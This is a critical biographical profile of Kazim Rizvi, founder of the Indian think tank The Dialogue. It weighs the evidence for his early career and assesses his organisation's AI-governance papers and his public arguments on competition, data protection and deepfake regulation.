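# Kazim Rizvi, Founding Director of The Dialogue

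## Education and career before The Dialogue

Kazim Rizvi is an Indian policy entrepreneur who founded and directs The Dialogue, a think tank in New Delhi that works mainly on technology. He has a background in law and, before The Dialogue, worked for a member of parliament and for the British High Commission. He now writes and speaks on how India should regulate data, digital markets and artificial intelligence. His position gives him no official power, and his influence depends on how Indian ministries write rules.

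Indian technology statutes tend to leave much of the detail to rules a ministry writes later. For the internet and AI, that is usually the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). Before a rule takes effect, the ministry normally holds a public consultation, in which it publishes a draft and invites written comments from anyone. Under a 2014 government policy, every ministry should keep a draft open for comment for at least 30 days, explain it in simple language and post a summary of the comments. The policy is not a statute, and ministries have sometimes skipped it. They also have wide discretion over what to change. When MeitY published draft rules under the data protection law in January 2025, it promised not to disclose individual submissions, so outsiders could compare the draft with the final text but could not see who had argued for the changes. The telecom regulator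 is more open. It posts the comments it receives and then takes a second round of replies to them.

Ministries also include outsiders on committees, such as MeitY's committee on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). CeRAI's *Advisory Activities*, a page from the responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, lists members including three MeitY officials and the head of the national cybercrime centre. It also lists a representative of the industry body for data security, a university representative, a legal representative and the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran.

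A think tank's comment on a draft has no more formal weight than a private citizen's. But a draft can be many pages of legal text, with comments due in a few weeks, and few citizens or small firms will read it closely. Think tanks employ people who do, and a director who can explain the draft at a roundtable or on television may get attention that a written comment would not.

### The evidence for Rizvi's early career

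Most of what is publicly known about Rizvi's earlier jobs comes from short author biographies on websites. According to the fullest, at People Matters, he worked in the office of "Mr. Jay Panda" and then led energy policy communications at the British High Commission in New Delhi. DailyO's *Kazim Rizvi* has nearly identical text, including the misprint "think-think" in its description of The Dialogue. Two editors are unlikely to have made that mistake independently, so both biographies probably come from one text that Rizvi or The Dialogue supplied, and they should count as one source.

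Later biographies show the same copying. The speaker page at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank (ITIF's *Kazim Rizvi*), shares its wording with *Mr Kazim Rizvi*, a speaker page for a June 2024 conference. Neither page mentions any job before The Dialogue.

Author notes are still some evidence of where a person worked, because publicly naming a former employer under one's own name is risky if the claim is false. The High Commission also appears in a 2024 speaker biography for Rizvi at Berlin Science Week. Author notes are much weaker evidence of how senior a job was, how long it lasted and what the person has chosen to leave out. None of Rizvi's notes gives dates for his early jobs.

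The only longer account is me.sh's *Kazim Rizvi*, a profile on a networking site, and it is a poor source. It reads as machine-written, with plenty of praise ("dynamic leader and visionary strategist") and no dates, and it ends with a list of unanswered questions, including one about why Rizvi founded The Dialogue. It is the only source for four claims, all unconfirmed: a law degree from Christ University, a job at the public relations firm Edelman, a link to the Swaniti Initiative and a founding role at the consultancy DeepStrat. The profile matches the author notes on law, Panda and the High Commission, but those details may have been copied from the notes, so the match is not evidence that the other claims are true.

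### Legal training

Rizvi's author page at Inc42, an Indian start-up publication, describes him as "a lawyer by profession", and Berlin Science Week uses the same phrase. Neither names a degree or a university. According to me.sh, Rizvi went to Sanskriti School and then took a BA LLB at Christ University's School of Law. The claim is plausible because the BA LLB, a five-year combined arts and law course that Indian students usually enter straight from school, is a common route into law.

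"Legal training" is a safer description of Rizvi's background than "lawyer by profession", which could mean more than the evidence supports. To argue cases in an Indian court, a law graduate must enrol with a state bar council and pass a national examination. Rizvi's biographies mention no enrolment, law firm or case. The People Matters note lists a post at the Indian National Bar Association, but that is a voluntary body and does not license advocates.

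Legal training may have been enough for the later work. Much of a good consultation response is legal reading, such as checking whether the draft defines its terms or whether a clause gives the ministry a power that the parent statute never granted. Someone with a law degree can do this without having practised.

### Public affairs and Parliament

If me.sh is right, Rizvi worked at Edelman as an account executive, usually a junior post, handling public affairs and advocacy. Public affairs staff at an agency track government activity, draft briefings and arrange meetings for clients who want to influence laws or policy. The job would have shown Rizvi how companies prepare a position before taking it to a ministry. The author notes at People Matters, DailyO and Inc42 don't mention Edelman, and it is unclear from me.sh whether the job came before or after the work for Panda.

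Rizvi's work for Baijayant "Jay" Panda, a politician from the eastern state of Odisha, is better supported, although the accounts differ on its form. According to the People Matters note, Rizvi worked in Panda's office. According to me.sh, he was a consultant to Panda through the Swaniti Initiative, a non-profit that helps members of parliament with research and development projects.

Swaniti did work with Panda. Puri's *Driving development culture home*, published in the newspaper Business Standard in May 2015, lists among Swaniti's projects a scheme to bring ambulances to Kendrapara, Panda's constituency. It does not mention Rizvi. Neither does Driving Change's *How Swaniti Helps Indian MPs Serve Constituents*, which describes a fellowship Swaniti began in 2015 that placed an associate with an MP for a year. If Swaniti paid Rizvi and placed him with Panda under a similar arrangement, that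 would reconcile the two versions, since he could fairly claim to have worked in Panda's office. But this is a guess, and nothing shows that Rizvi held the fellowship.

Panda is now a national vice-president of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, but joined it only in March 2019. Panda had sat in Parliament since 2000 for the Biju Janata Dal (BJD), a regional party in Odisha. The BJD suspended Panda in January 2018. Panda resigned from the party that May, left Parliament in July, and did not return until June 2024, when Rizvi had already been running The Dialogue for years. If Rizvi worked for a sitting MP, according to me.sh, the job therefore ended by July 2018, and Panda was a BJD politician for all or nearly all of it. Puri also identified Panda as a BJD MP in a 2015 report. The job is therefore not evidence of a tie between Rizvi and the BJP.

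Such a job would have involved helping an MP set up pilot projects in the constituency. An Indian MP represents about 2.5 million people on average, according to Driving Change, and Swaniti's founder, Rwitwika Bhattacharya, told the outlet that politicians complained of lacking support. According to Puri, Swaniti's consultants asked the MP for a vision of the constituency, then visited it to find a pilot project that the MP could later expand. The last and hardest step was finding money and getting officials, companies and local bodies to act together. MPs paid nothing, because foundations and other donors covered Swaniti's annual budget of 25 million rupees. The consultants learned that corporate social responsibility funds were the quickest way to start a pilot, since money from central government schemes was so hard to get. By 2015 Swaniti was working with 95 MPs, 63 of them from the BJP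 and 17 from the Congress party.

Most of those projects concerned things like ponds, cold storage and drinking water. The closest to technology regulation was an open data policy for the state of Sikkim. Swaniti also does work more like a think tank's. Swaniti Initiative's *Engagement with Parliamentarians* lists research on request, expert briefings and legislative support, and the organisation acts as secretariat for groups of MPs concerned with children and with clean air. Anyone who did this work would learn to deal with several parties at once, and would learn that a short, timely brief can reach a legislator who has nobody on staff to write one.

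Rizvi may also have learned from Panda's own work as an MP. Panda introduced several private members' bills, which are bills from MPs who are not ministers. These rarely become law in India, but they put an argument on the record. One, in 2012, sought to narrow Section 66A of the Information Technology Act, a broadly worded offence covering online messages, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2015. Another would have required plain packaging for tobacco, and Panda held consultations on it with public health organisations in Delhi and Bhubaneswar. Rizvi's part in any of this is unknown, and he may not have been in Panda's office at the time. Still, an office like Panda's was a good place to see how outside groups could help an MP.

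### The British High Commission

Rizvi's job at the British High Commission in India is the best supported of the early jobs. People Matters, Berlin Science Week and me.sh all mention it, although Rizvi may be the ultimate source for all three. According to People Matters, Rizvi led energy policy communications. On me.sh, the title is Strategic Engagement and Communications Advisor for the Energy, Climate and Growth Unit, and the employer is the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office. These descriptions are consistent, since the High Commission was that ministry's mission in India. According to me.sh, Rizvi also completed the ministry's course in international communications.

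A speech given in Kolkata and published on the British government's website, *We have a shared purpose on energy and the environment*, gives an idea of the message such a unit had to convey, though nothing connects Rizvi to the speech. The speaker cited Britain's legal target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 80% by 2050 and a first India-UK Energy Dialogue, at which the two governments had agreed priorities on power and renewables. He or she then praised a joint venture between a British energy company and an Indian partner. The speech combines diplomacy with trade promotion, and a communications adviser would have to make both clear to Indian officials, businesses and reporters.

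A foreign mission cannot set Indian energy policy. Like a think tank, it has to persuade people through events, evidence and patient contact with officials. Everybody knows whose interests a High Commission represents, but the head of a think tank has to convince people that its research does not simply follow its funders. Diplomatic communications and agency work give little practice in that.

### The DeepStrat question

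According to me.sh, Rizvi was a founding partner of DeepStrat before joining the Foreign Office, but DeepStrat's *Our Team* page lists only three founders: the journalist Saikat Datta, the cybersecurity researcher Anand Venkatanarayanan, and Nandkumar Saravade, a retired police officer who was the first chief executive of the Reserve Bank of India's technology subsidiary. Rizvi is also not among the eight strategic advisers and two executives listed there.

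A current staff page cannot establish who was at DeepStrat at the start. An early partner who left might no longer be listed, and "founding partner" can describe someone who joined in the first months without being a legal founder. The software at me.sh may also have overstated a smaller connection or invented one. Rizvi's author notes do not mention the firm, which is a little odd if the role was real, because people usually mention founding roles. The present evidence does not justify including DeepStrat in a list of Rizvi's jobs.

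### The move into technology policy

None of these jobs explains why Rizvi settled on technology, and none of the written biographies gives a reason. He discussed the question, or something close to it, in an interview with Gautam Marwah. The published summary, The Indianaut Podcast's *The Dialogue Founder Kazim Rizvi*, lists his "origin story" among the topics but does not retell it.

The interview summary says Rizvi focuses on "technology, energy, strategic affairs, and development studies". Energy was the subject of his work at the High Commission, and development was Swaniti's field. The interview dates from the pandemic, since the show's episode list (Marwah, 2023) places it just after an episode on COVID-19's effect on restaurants. So Rizvi was already running The Dialogue when his listed interests still covered four fields. His speaker biographies from 2024 and 2025 mention only technology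 and its place in policy and society.

That pattern suggests a gradual narrowing of Rizvi's focus, much of it after The Dialogue was founded, more than a sudden move from energy to technology. But the evidence is thin. The undated People Matters note describes Rizvi as producing research on technology policy when The Dialogue was still an "emerging" organisation, so technology may have been his main interest from early on, and the other three fields may have stayed in the podcast's introduction out of habit.

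## Running The Dialogue and outside advisory roles

### Founding, subjects and staff

Rizvi's public account of how The Dialogue began is one sentence in *In conversation with Kazim Rizvi on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows*, a 2018 interview on the website of Crayon Data, a data analytics company. He said "a few frustrated Indians" founded it in 2017. The plural implies that others took part, but he didn't name them, and his author notes call him the founder or founding director without mentioning a co-founder. The others may have been legal founders, early employees or friends who helped.

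The Dialogue's legal form is also unknown. An Indian non-profit can be a trust, a society or a company under section 8 of the Companies Act. The form affects how easily people can check a non-profit's finances, because companies file annual accounts in a national register open to public search.

In 2018 Rizvi listed The Dialogue's subjects as technology, strategic affairs, sustainability and development, which fits the broad interests in his early biographies. SCC Online's *The Dialogue*, a later introduction to a column that The Dialogue's staff write for the Indian legal publisher, lists only digital subjects: privacy, encryption, online safety, internet freedom, e-commerce, online gaming, the future of work, intermediary liability (when a platform is legally responsible for what its users post), and technology for finance, health and women's health. The introduction is undated, but it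 cites a ranking from January 2021, so it must be later than that.

Inc42 describes The Dialogue as a "horizontal institution" that does policy research, public discourse and capacity building. "Horizontal" probably refers to working across sectors rather than to a flat structure, since its staff have an ordinary hierarchy of job titles. Shekar, Sahiba and colleagues list their posts in *Principles for Enabling Responsible AI Innovations in India* (2023) as one programme manager, one senior programme manager and two research associates. In *Navigating the AI Horizon* (2024), Sahiba names two more people who worked on a follow-up report. The two reports have six authors in total, which does not show how many people The Dialogue employs.

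Kamesh Shekar, the first author in 2023, leads The Dialogue's privacy and data governance team and its AI team, according to his *Speaker Bio* for 4YFN, a start-up conference. The Dialogue also has at least one outside adviser, Subhajit Basu, a professor of law and technology. He hoped the collaboration would "amplify the collective voice of the Global South", according to the University of Leeds' notice, *Professor Subhajit Basu appointed International Advisor of The Dialogue*. The notice gives no date, duties or pay for the role.

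### The Pennsylvania ranking

The Dialogue's best-known credential is a place among the world's "Top 10 think-tanks to watch out for", which SCC Online attributes to the University of Pennsylvania's 2021 rankings. The *2020 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report* (McGann, 2021) ranked "Dialogue (India)" ninth of 109 in a table headed "Think Tanks to Watch in 2020". The university released the report on 28 January 2021, which explains the two dates. The entry gives only a name and a country, so identifying it as Rizvi's organisation relies on The Dialogue's own claim. ThePrint's *More visible & vocal* reported the same result under the name "Dialogue India". The only Indian organisation ranked higher was the Observer Research Foundation, in fifth place.

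The index is a reputation survey. McGann's programme invited 44,992 people, including think tank staff, journalists, donors and officials, and about 9% of them completed some or all of the questionnaire. It had 60 questions and took 16.3 minutes on average. Expert panels then helped refine the lists. McGann acknowledged that the programme had no budget, staff or field research, but was confident in the results because so many people took part.

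Having many respondents doesn't help much if few of them have read the work they are ranking. The category is also odd, because "to watch" suggests promising newcomers, yet the Hoover Institution and Brookings, both about a century old, came first and second. The Dialogue placed above Chatham House, which came 82nd, and the National Bureau of Economic Research, which came 85th, but it would be strange to conclude that a three-year-old think tank in New Delhi did better research than either.

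The ninth place suggests that The Dialogue had become known to some people in the field within about three years, a fair achievement for a new organisation. It is weak evidence about the quality of the research, and it doesn't show that the research led a ministry to change a rule.

### From a question to a publication

In the 2018 interview, Rizvi said The Dialogue tried to produce good research and get it to "the right people". He thought other organisations did both, but "in silos". He wanted staff to write in simple language and work with government, universities, civil society and industry.

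There is no record of who chooses The Dialogue's research questions, but the timing of its work suggests that the legislative calendar influences them a good deal. When Rizvi spoke to Crayon Data, the government was consulting on a data protection bill, and The Dialogue had recently released a paper on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows. It had also studied one of the bill's disputed parts, data localisation, which is the requirement to store data inside the country. Shekar and colleagues were still checking sources for their AI paper in August 2023, the month India enacted its data protection law.

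The research for both AI reports was largely desk work. According to Sahiba, staff working on the second report surveyed existing AI regulation, identified recurring principles, and worked out what each would require in particular industries. This method suits a small policy team because it relies more on legal reading than on laboratories or large surveys. Its weakness is that governments may copy principles from one another, so a principle's popularity is not evidence that it works.

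Outside experts may then review the draft, as four did in 2023. Roundtables are another way to get comments and would fit Rizvi's description of working with several kinds of "stakeholders". However, there is no documented roundtable for either AI report. People Matters describes Rizvi as a speaker at roundtables held by other civil society organisations.

Staff can then turn the research into shorter pieces. Sahiba summarised the second AI report for Tech Policy Press, an online publication, and staff can regularly reach lawyers through the SCC Online column. They could also use the research to respond to public consultations, although there is no record of a response based on either AI report.

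Rizvi's role is visible mainly at the end of this process. He released the 2018 paper at a conference and then explained its argument in the interview. He is neither an author nor a listed reviewer of the 2023 paper, and Shekar is its contact for correspondence. A director would normally also hire staff, raise money and approve publications, but the public record does not show how Rizvi does any of this. The phrase "delivered multiple research projects" in the People Matters note could mean that he wrote, supervised or presented them.

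### The 2023 paper on responsible AI

Shekar wrote *Principles for Enabling Responsible AI Innovations in India* with Jameela Sahiba, Bhavya Birla and Garima Saxena. They began by objecting that existing work on AI risk put nearly all the responsibility on developers, when a customer can misuse even a carefully tested system. They compared this to a cylinder of cooking gas, which can cause an accident if a household handles it badly, even if the manufacturer has taken every precaution.

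They divided responsibility among three groups. Developers build an AI system, deployers use it in a service, and the "impact population" is the people who use it or are affected by it. A company that is both developer and deployer takes on both sets of duties.

The paper also separates "impacts" from "harms". An impact is something measurable about the system, such as its error rate, while a harm is what happens to people when somebody acts on the output. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model that underrates applicants from one district. The skewed scores are the impact, and the harm comes when the bank refuses loans because of them. The developer could have found the skew in testing, and the bank could have had a person check the refusals.

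Shekar and colleagues applied this scheme to five problems:

- exclusion
- false predictions
- copyright infringement
- privacy infringement
- information disorder, meaning the spread of false or misleading material

They chose these because reported cases were somewhat more common. Information disorder shows most clearly why they included the public. A chatbot may invent a claim, but much of the damage comes when people pass it on to friends who believe it. Copyright fits the scheme less well, since a developer can copy protected work during training, before any deployer or user is involved.

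The principles themselves are mostly borrowed. Shekar and colleagues drew on Indian government papers and on foreign and international frameworks, including the five principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019:

- inclusive growth and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

They added a division of labour, because the same principle can require different things of different groups. Accountability may require a developer to have sound internal processes and board supervision, and a deployer to open its processes to the people its decisions affect.

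The guidance sets out duties for each stage of a system's life. Developers have duties during planning and design, data collection and processing, model building, validation, and deployment. Deployers have duties when they operate the system, and the public has duties when using it directly. A final chapter makes the government responsible for coordinating its regulators, cooperating with other countries and working with companies.

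Shekar and colleagues preferred principles to detailed rules partly because definitions of AI become outdated so quickly. The OECD's 2019 definition covered predictions, recommendations and decisions but not generated content, so they read it as excluding the generative AI systems that were booming by 2023. They also cited the Collingridge dilemma, in which a government that regulates a technology early does not yet know its harms, but one that waits may find it too entrenched to control. Principles can survive a change in technology better than a narrow definition can, but they may make it hard for a company to tell whether it has complied and for a regulator to prove that it has not.

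The paper's claim to fill a gap is somewhat overstated. According to one of its own footnotes, the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, and a framework from the US standards agency NIST already discussed the roles of other groups. The paper has about 18 pages of guidance for developers, four for deployers and one for the public. That may be reasonable, since developers make decisions at more stages, but it leaves the most distinctive part of the proposal the least developed.

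Giving duties to the public is also the part most open to objection. The gas cylinder comparison works for a chatbot user who can choose whether to share an answer, but it works badly for a loan applicant who never sees the model and may not know the bank uses one. The applicant needs a way to challenge the decision more than advice on responsible use.

Four people reviewed the paper:

- Reggie Townsend, head of data ethics at the software company SAS and a member of a committee advising the US president on AI
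- Mitisha Gaur, formerly an AI researcher at the Italian data protection authority
- Archana Gulati, a retired Indian civil servant who had run the mergers division of the Competition Commission of India (CCI) and was advising a law firm
- Ingrid Soares, a lawyer at the firm Mattos Filho and a specialist in AI governance for the private sector

The four reviewers brought experience of regulation in several countries. Soares had co-written an article that the paper cites for its account of Brazilian law, so she was well placed to catch errors there but was not a fully independent check. None of the four appears as a representative of consumers or of people affected by AI decisions, a noticeable absence given the paper's theme. Shekar and colleagues took responsibility for any remaining errors.

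The paper dates from when the government was considering rules for high-risk AI in a proposed Digital India Act. MeitY did not release its non-binding AI guidelines until November 2025.

### Later work on AI

The follow-up report, *Towards Trustworthy AI*, was meant to make the principles more specific. Sahiba and Shekar wrote it with Rama Veda Shree and Bhoomika Agarwal, again without Rizvi as an author. Sahiba said in March 2024 that it has nine principles. Several match the OECD's, but the list also includes privacy, human autonomy and contestability, which means that people such as the loan applicant can challenge a decision.

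The report applies each principle to finance and healthcare, and separates technical measures from organisational ones. To make a financial system more transparent, for example, a firm might document it, audit it and choose a model that is easier to explain. It might also set up an ethics committee and teach customers how the system works. Suggestions for hospitals include interpretable systems, outside audits, informed consent and training for medical staff. These measures are more useful to a bank or hospital than a general call for transparency, but Sahiba mentions no trial in which an institution adopted them and checked whether they helped.

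The record is thinner for 2025 and 2026, and no staff paper on AI is documented from either year. In February 2026, Sahiba spoke on a panel at the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting that India hosted in New Delhi. *THE TALK* (2026), a bulletin from the Indian consumer policy group CUTS, lists her as The Dialogue's Associate Director, AI and Public Affairs. Her fellow panellists included two members of parliament, a senior foreign ministry official and the head of privacy and AI governance at the technology company Wipro.

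### Funding

Who funds The Dialogue could not be established. No statement of its funders has come to light, and neither has any reporting on them.

Some other Indian think tanks disclose at least part of this information. ThePrint found that the Takshashila Institution named donors on its website, and that PRS Legislative Research said its early funding came from the Ford Foundation and later Google.org. Money was scarce in the sector. The Observer Research Foundation, which ThePrint called India's best-endowed think tank, raised about 300 million rupees in 2019–20, a twentieth of what Brookings raised. Yamini Aiyar, then head of the Centre for Policy Research, complained that donors preferred funding individual projects to building institutions. The economist Shamika Ravi wanted a firewall between researchers and their funders.

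These are facts about other organisations. The Dialogue might depend on companies, foundations, individuals or some mixture, and the lack of a known statement about its funding is not evidence for any of these. *Big Tech Lobbying in India*, in which the Dutch research group SOMO criticises company-funded policy work, does not name The Dialogue, so it contains no specific accusation for Rizvi to answer.

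### Appointments and speaking invitations

Rizvi has one documented outside appointment, as co-chair for public policy at the Indian National Bar Association. He held it by December 2018, when the introduction to the Crayon Data interview mentioned it. The People Matters note, which shares the interview's wording, also lists the post, but neither source gives start or end dates or any duties. His later speaker pages at ITIF and the June 2024 conference omit it, perhaps because it had ended or because the pages are only a few lines long.

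Those two pages record invitations to speak. The September 2025 session at ITIF was about bringing developing countries into an American alliance on AI, and the June 2024 session, which lasted 40 minutes, was about national data regulation. Such an invitation suggests that the organisers thought Rizvi worth hearing, but it does not make him an adviser to the host.

Rizvi has no documented membership of a government committee. His author notes mention stakeholder consultations, but speaking at one does not make someone a member of a body that drafts recommendations. The notes would probably mention a formal government appointment, but none does. He may have advised officials informally or sat briefly on a little-publicised committee. People do move from think tanks into government in India. Ashok Malik, a former Observer Research Foundation fellow, became a policy adviser at the foreign ministry,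 according to ThePrint.

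## Public arguments on data, competition and AI

### Where Rizvi speaks

Rizvi argues publicly mostly in short signed articles, often written with a colleague from The Dialogue, and in comments to reporters when a ministry publishes a draft. Entrepreneur's author page lists two of his articles, one on data for AI and one on e-commerce policy. DailyO lists another on cybersecurity, in which he calls on India to lead on "digital peace". In 2025 he co-wrote articles on data protection for The Week, a news magazine, and on competition for the newspaper Deccan Chronicle.

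His panel appearances are harder to report. In June 2024 he was on two panels at the Privacy Symposium, a data protection conference. According to the programme entry, *Major National Data Protection Regulation Developments* (2024), the first focused on British, Canadian and Indian regulation and on whether national rules are converging. The second, listed in *Mr Kazim Rizvi*, was an hour-long session the next day on whether privacy limits or speeds up economic development. The organisers wanted speakers to "move beyond position statements" and discuss evidence.

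The third panel was ITIF's September 2025 webinar, *What It Will Take to Bring the Global South into the US*. The Trump administration had announced a plan to export complete American AI systems, from chips to technical standards, partly to keep other countries from buying Chinese ones. The panel, which included Rizvi and speakers from the chipmaker Qualcomm, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the DoT Network, discussed what the United States would have to offer. ITIF itself held that Washington should help countries build local capacity and avoid a "values contest".

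No transcript of these three panels was found, nor any recording or transcript of Rizvi on television. This account of his views therefore relies on the articles, press quotations and written interviews.

### The Digital Competition Bill

India's competition law relies mainly on ex-post enforcement, in which the regulator, the CCI, investigates companies case by case after a suspected breach. The draft Digital Competition Bill, published in March 2024, would add ex-ante regulation, rules that bind designated companies before anyone has proved harm. A company could be designated if, for example, it had a turnover in India of at least 40 billion rupees and at least 10 million users there. It could then no longer favour its own products on its platform, or use private data about sellers on the platform to compete with them. The maximum fine would be 10% of worldwide turnover.

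In *Striking The Right Balance*, a 2025 Deccan Chronicle article, Rizvi and Agarwal argued against rushing the bill. They blamed the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) for high compliance costs and for driving start-ups abroad, and they expected Britain's newer law to work more slowly than its supporters had promised. India's existing procedure, by contrast, had settled a case over Google's Android TV software about a year after the investigation report. They concluded that India should study its digital markets first and then impose obligations aimed at the harms it finds. They also wanted more money and staff for the CCI.

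#### The cost of the European rules

As their main evidence on Europe, Rizvi and Agarwal write that the DMA and its companion, the Digital Services Act, "could imply" an immediate cost to European companies of €71 billion, or 0.3% of the EU's GDP. They qualify the figure with "reportedly" but name no source, and its origin could not be traced. The amount and the percentage also don't quite match, since the EU's GDP was about €18 trillion in 2024, which would make €71 billion nearer 0.4%.

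The Hans India's *Striking the right balance*, an interview with Rizvi that closely follows the article, presents the figure more firmly, with the two laws "reportedly" already costing companies that amount. The change appears in the newspaper's paraphrase, not in a quotation, so it may not be Rizvi's.

Because the total combines two laws, it would be a poor guide to the Indian bill even if it were accurate. The Digital Services Act is largely about illegal content and how platforms moderate it, which the Indian bill does not cover. The DMA's obligations apply to only seven companies, most of them American. Any cost to other European firms must be indirect, such as higher prices or worse service on those companies' platforms.

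This seriously weakens the claim about start-ups, since a start-up has no DMA obligations to escape. Some may leave Europe because of other rules, or because American investors have more money, but Rizvi and Agarwal give no example of one that left because of the DMA. They mention that the law may have slowed European venture capital, but only as speculation. Their worry makes somewhat more sense in India, where the draft would let the CCI designate a company that falls below the thresholds, so a fast-growing firm could not be sure it was exempt.

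#### Twelve months in India and in Britain

The comparison with Britain is unfair because it measures the two countries' timelines from different starting points. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has nine months from opening an investigation, or twelve with an extension, to decide whether a company has "strategic market status". Rizvi and Agarwal start counting in India when the investigation ends. The CCI ordered the Android TV investigation in June 2021 and approved the settlement in April 2025. The case took about 46 months, and nearly three years had passed before the twelve months that Rizvi and Agarwal count. The CMA opened its investigation of Google's search business in January 2025 and gave Google strategic market status that October.

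After designating a company in Britain, the CMA must still consult on its requirements for the company's conduct and impose them, so Rizvi and Agarwal are right that the full process takes longer than the statutory deadline suggests. But they also count the six months that the CMA may spend on an enforcement investigation, which concerns a suspected breach of a requirement already in force. The company has to comply with that requirement during the investigation.

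The results also differ in scope. A British designation lasts five years and can support several requirements, while the Android TV settlement covered one product. Google agreed to license its app store and related services for televisions separately, so manufacturers in India would not have to take a whole bundle of Google apps.

A better argument for the Indian procedure than the article's is that it could now resolve cases much sooner. Settlements became available only in March 2024, when the Android TV case was already almost three years old, and a company can now also offer commitments before the investigator reports. The Android TV case can't show whether companies will make good offers that early.

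#### The case for acting early

Supporters of the bill think ex-post enforcement comes too late once a market has "tipped", meaning one company is so far ahead that rivals can't catch up. Suppose two apps connect shoppers with small shops. Each shop that joins the larger app makes it more useful to shoppers, and more shoppers attract more shops. If that app then bars its shops from offering lower prices elsewhere, the smaller app may close within two years, and fining the larger app in the fourth year won't bring it back.

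Parliament's finance committee used much the same reasoning when it proposed an ex-ante law in December 2022. It had some support from the record of the CCI, which ordered an investigation of Google's Android software for phones in April 2019 and did not decide the case until October 2022. Google then appealed. Rizvi and Agarwal's only answer to the problem of delay is that settlements can be quick, but their example took nearly four years.

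Still, digital markets do not always tip permanently. Paytm had an early lead in Indian mobile payments, but PhonePe and Google Pay overtook it. Rules made in advance can also forbid something customers like, such as a map that opens directly from a search result. The case for such rules therefore depends heavily on how often Indian digital markets tip permanently and what conduct causes it. A market study could help answer both questions.

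This makes Rizvi and Agarwal's conclusion stronger than the premises they offer for it. Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, found that the government had made no impact assessment for the bill, which is a good reason for a study whatever happened in Europe. As Rizvi and Agarwal point out, the finance committee itself had since asked for market studies before any new law. A study would delay the law, and a dominant company could carry on as before in the meantime. But the delay need not be long, since the CCI finished a study of e-commerce in about nine months in 2019–20.

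According to SOMO, the government withdrew the draft in August 2025, before it reached Parliament, and promised to do a market study and then refine the text. SOMO calls this a pause and considers the bill's future unclear.

### The innovation argument and company money

SOMO blames the withdrawal on lobbying. Google, Meta and Uber argued that the bill would harm innovation, as did industry bodies they belonged to. Technology companies also funded consultancies and think tanks, whose events and reports made the same argument. The companies could then cite that work to support their position, which an unnamed researcher quoted by SOMO called "a loop".

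SOMO gives two examples. MediaNama, an Indian technology policy outlet, held an event on the bill in April 2024 with funding from companies including Meta and Google, which also took part. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, criticised the bill without disclosing in those comments that Amazon and Meta fund it.

SOMO names neither Rizvi nor The Dialogue. Rizvi and Agarwal make the same innovation argument as Google, but people can believe it without being paid to, so this is not evidence that they took Google's money. SOMO's account of why the bill failed is also open to some doubt. It relies partly on the unnamed researcher, and lobbying in Delhi was not the only pressure on the government. SOMO itself reports that American trade associations asked the Trump administration to treat the bill as a trade barrier, when India had already given up other digital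 measures to avoid tariffs.

The one documented link between Google and The Dialogue's events is a February 2026 meeting in Washington, which Google sponsored (Omaar and Kertai 2026, *Event Recap*). The Dialogue held it with the Center for Data Innovation, the part of ITIF that ran the September webinar. Two of the speakers worked for Google and one for Amazon Web Services. David Weller, one of the Google speakers, argued that regulation should support innovation and competitiveness alongside safety. Omaar and Kertai do not mention Rizvi, the amount of the sponsorship or which host received it.

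The meeting took place after the competition article appeared, and sponsoring one event is not evidence that Google paid for the article or influenced it. But The Dialogue's other funders are unknown, and the article gives only the two writers' names and job titles. A closing sentence on funding would have let readers know whether any company affected by the bill was paying the writers' employer.

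### From data flows to AI training

Rizvi's earliest known argument about AI was that it needed data from other countries. In *The Importance of Data in Artificial Intelligence*, Rizvi (2018) argued that India should make cross-border data flows easier because AI learns from data and any one country's data is tiny compared with the world's. He wrote that "the principle of the more the merrier applies," and gave the example of the airline Ryanair using AI to plan a route between London and Geneva, which would require data from both cities.

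Rizvi argued against data localisation. In an undated interview with PC-Tablet about the same research (*Exclusive Interaction with Mr. Kazim Rizvi, Founding Director of The Dialogue*), he complained that the government was promoting AI while restricting the data AI relies on. He cited the central bank's order that companies store all payment data in India. That December, he told Crayon Data that localisation could take up to 1% off India's growth and would hurt start-ups and small businesses most. The growth estimate came from The Dialogue's own study.

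The argument is stronger against some kinds of localisation than others. A rule that data must stay in India reduces the data a foreign developer can use. But for most personal data, the government's 2018 draft law required only that a company keep a copy in India, and the original could still leave the country. That would have added storage costs without reducing anyone's training data. More data is also not always better, since Ryanair would learn little about Geneva from millions of extra records of journeys in Delhi.

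Rizvi told Crayon Data that developers should build in privacy from the start. He suggested techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to keep anyone from working out an individual's data. He also thought the draft law's provisions on surveillance and the regulator's independence needed more work.

India later moved towards Rizvi's position on cross-border data transfers. Its 2023 data protection law allows companies to send personal data abroad unless the government restricts the destination, although the 2025 rules let the government require the largest companies to keep some data in India.

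By then Rizvi was more concerned about another limit on AI. In *India's DPDP Rules 2025*, Rizvi and Sharma (2025) welcomed the new rules overall but worried about the law's exemption for public data, which depends on who published the information. An AI developer may use a woman's job title without her consent if she posted it herself, but the exemption may not apply if her employer put it on a public staff page. Developers collect web pages in bulk and can rarely tell which case applies, so Rizvi and Sharma thought the uncertainty made it difficult to train or adapt models in India.

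The difficulty is real, but it comes partly from the law's purpose. The woman did not choose to publish the staff page, and a broader exemption would remove her control over it. Rizvi and Sharma don't discuss that trade-off or propose new wording. They also worried about ordinary services that handle one person's data at another's request. For example, a gift company gets the recipient's address from the buyer, but the law gives the company no clear basis for using it.

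### Deepfakes, the AI guidelines and a possible law

In October 2025, MeitY proposed rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media. CLT-NLIU's *The Labelling Mandate* (2026) explains that the draft would require a label to cover at least 10% of an AI-generated image or run through the first 10% of an audio clip. Large platforms would also have to ask users whether they had used AI and check the answers. Rizvi told Rediff (2025) that labelling would be hard at such a scale because so much online content is already "synthetically altered in some form".

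He had a point about the definition, which covered computer-modified content that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". In the PC-Tablet interview, Rizvi had described phones that combine several exposures to brighten a photograph taken in the dark. Read literally, the draft might have required a label on such a photograph. If most pictures carry a label, people will stop noticing it on the fake ones. But this is more an argument for a narrower definition than against labels, because a fabricated video of a politician is much easier to define than "altered content" in general.

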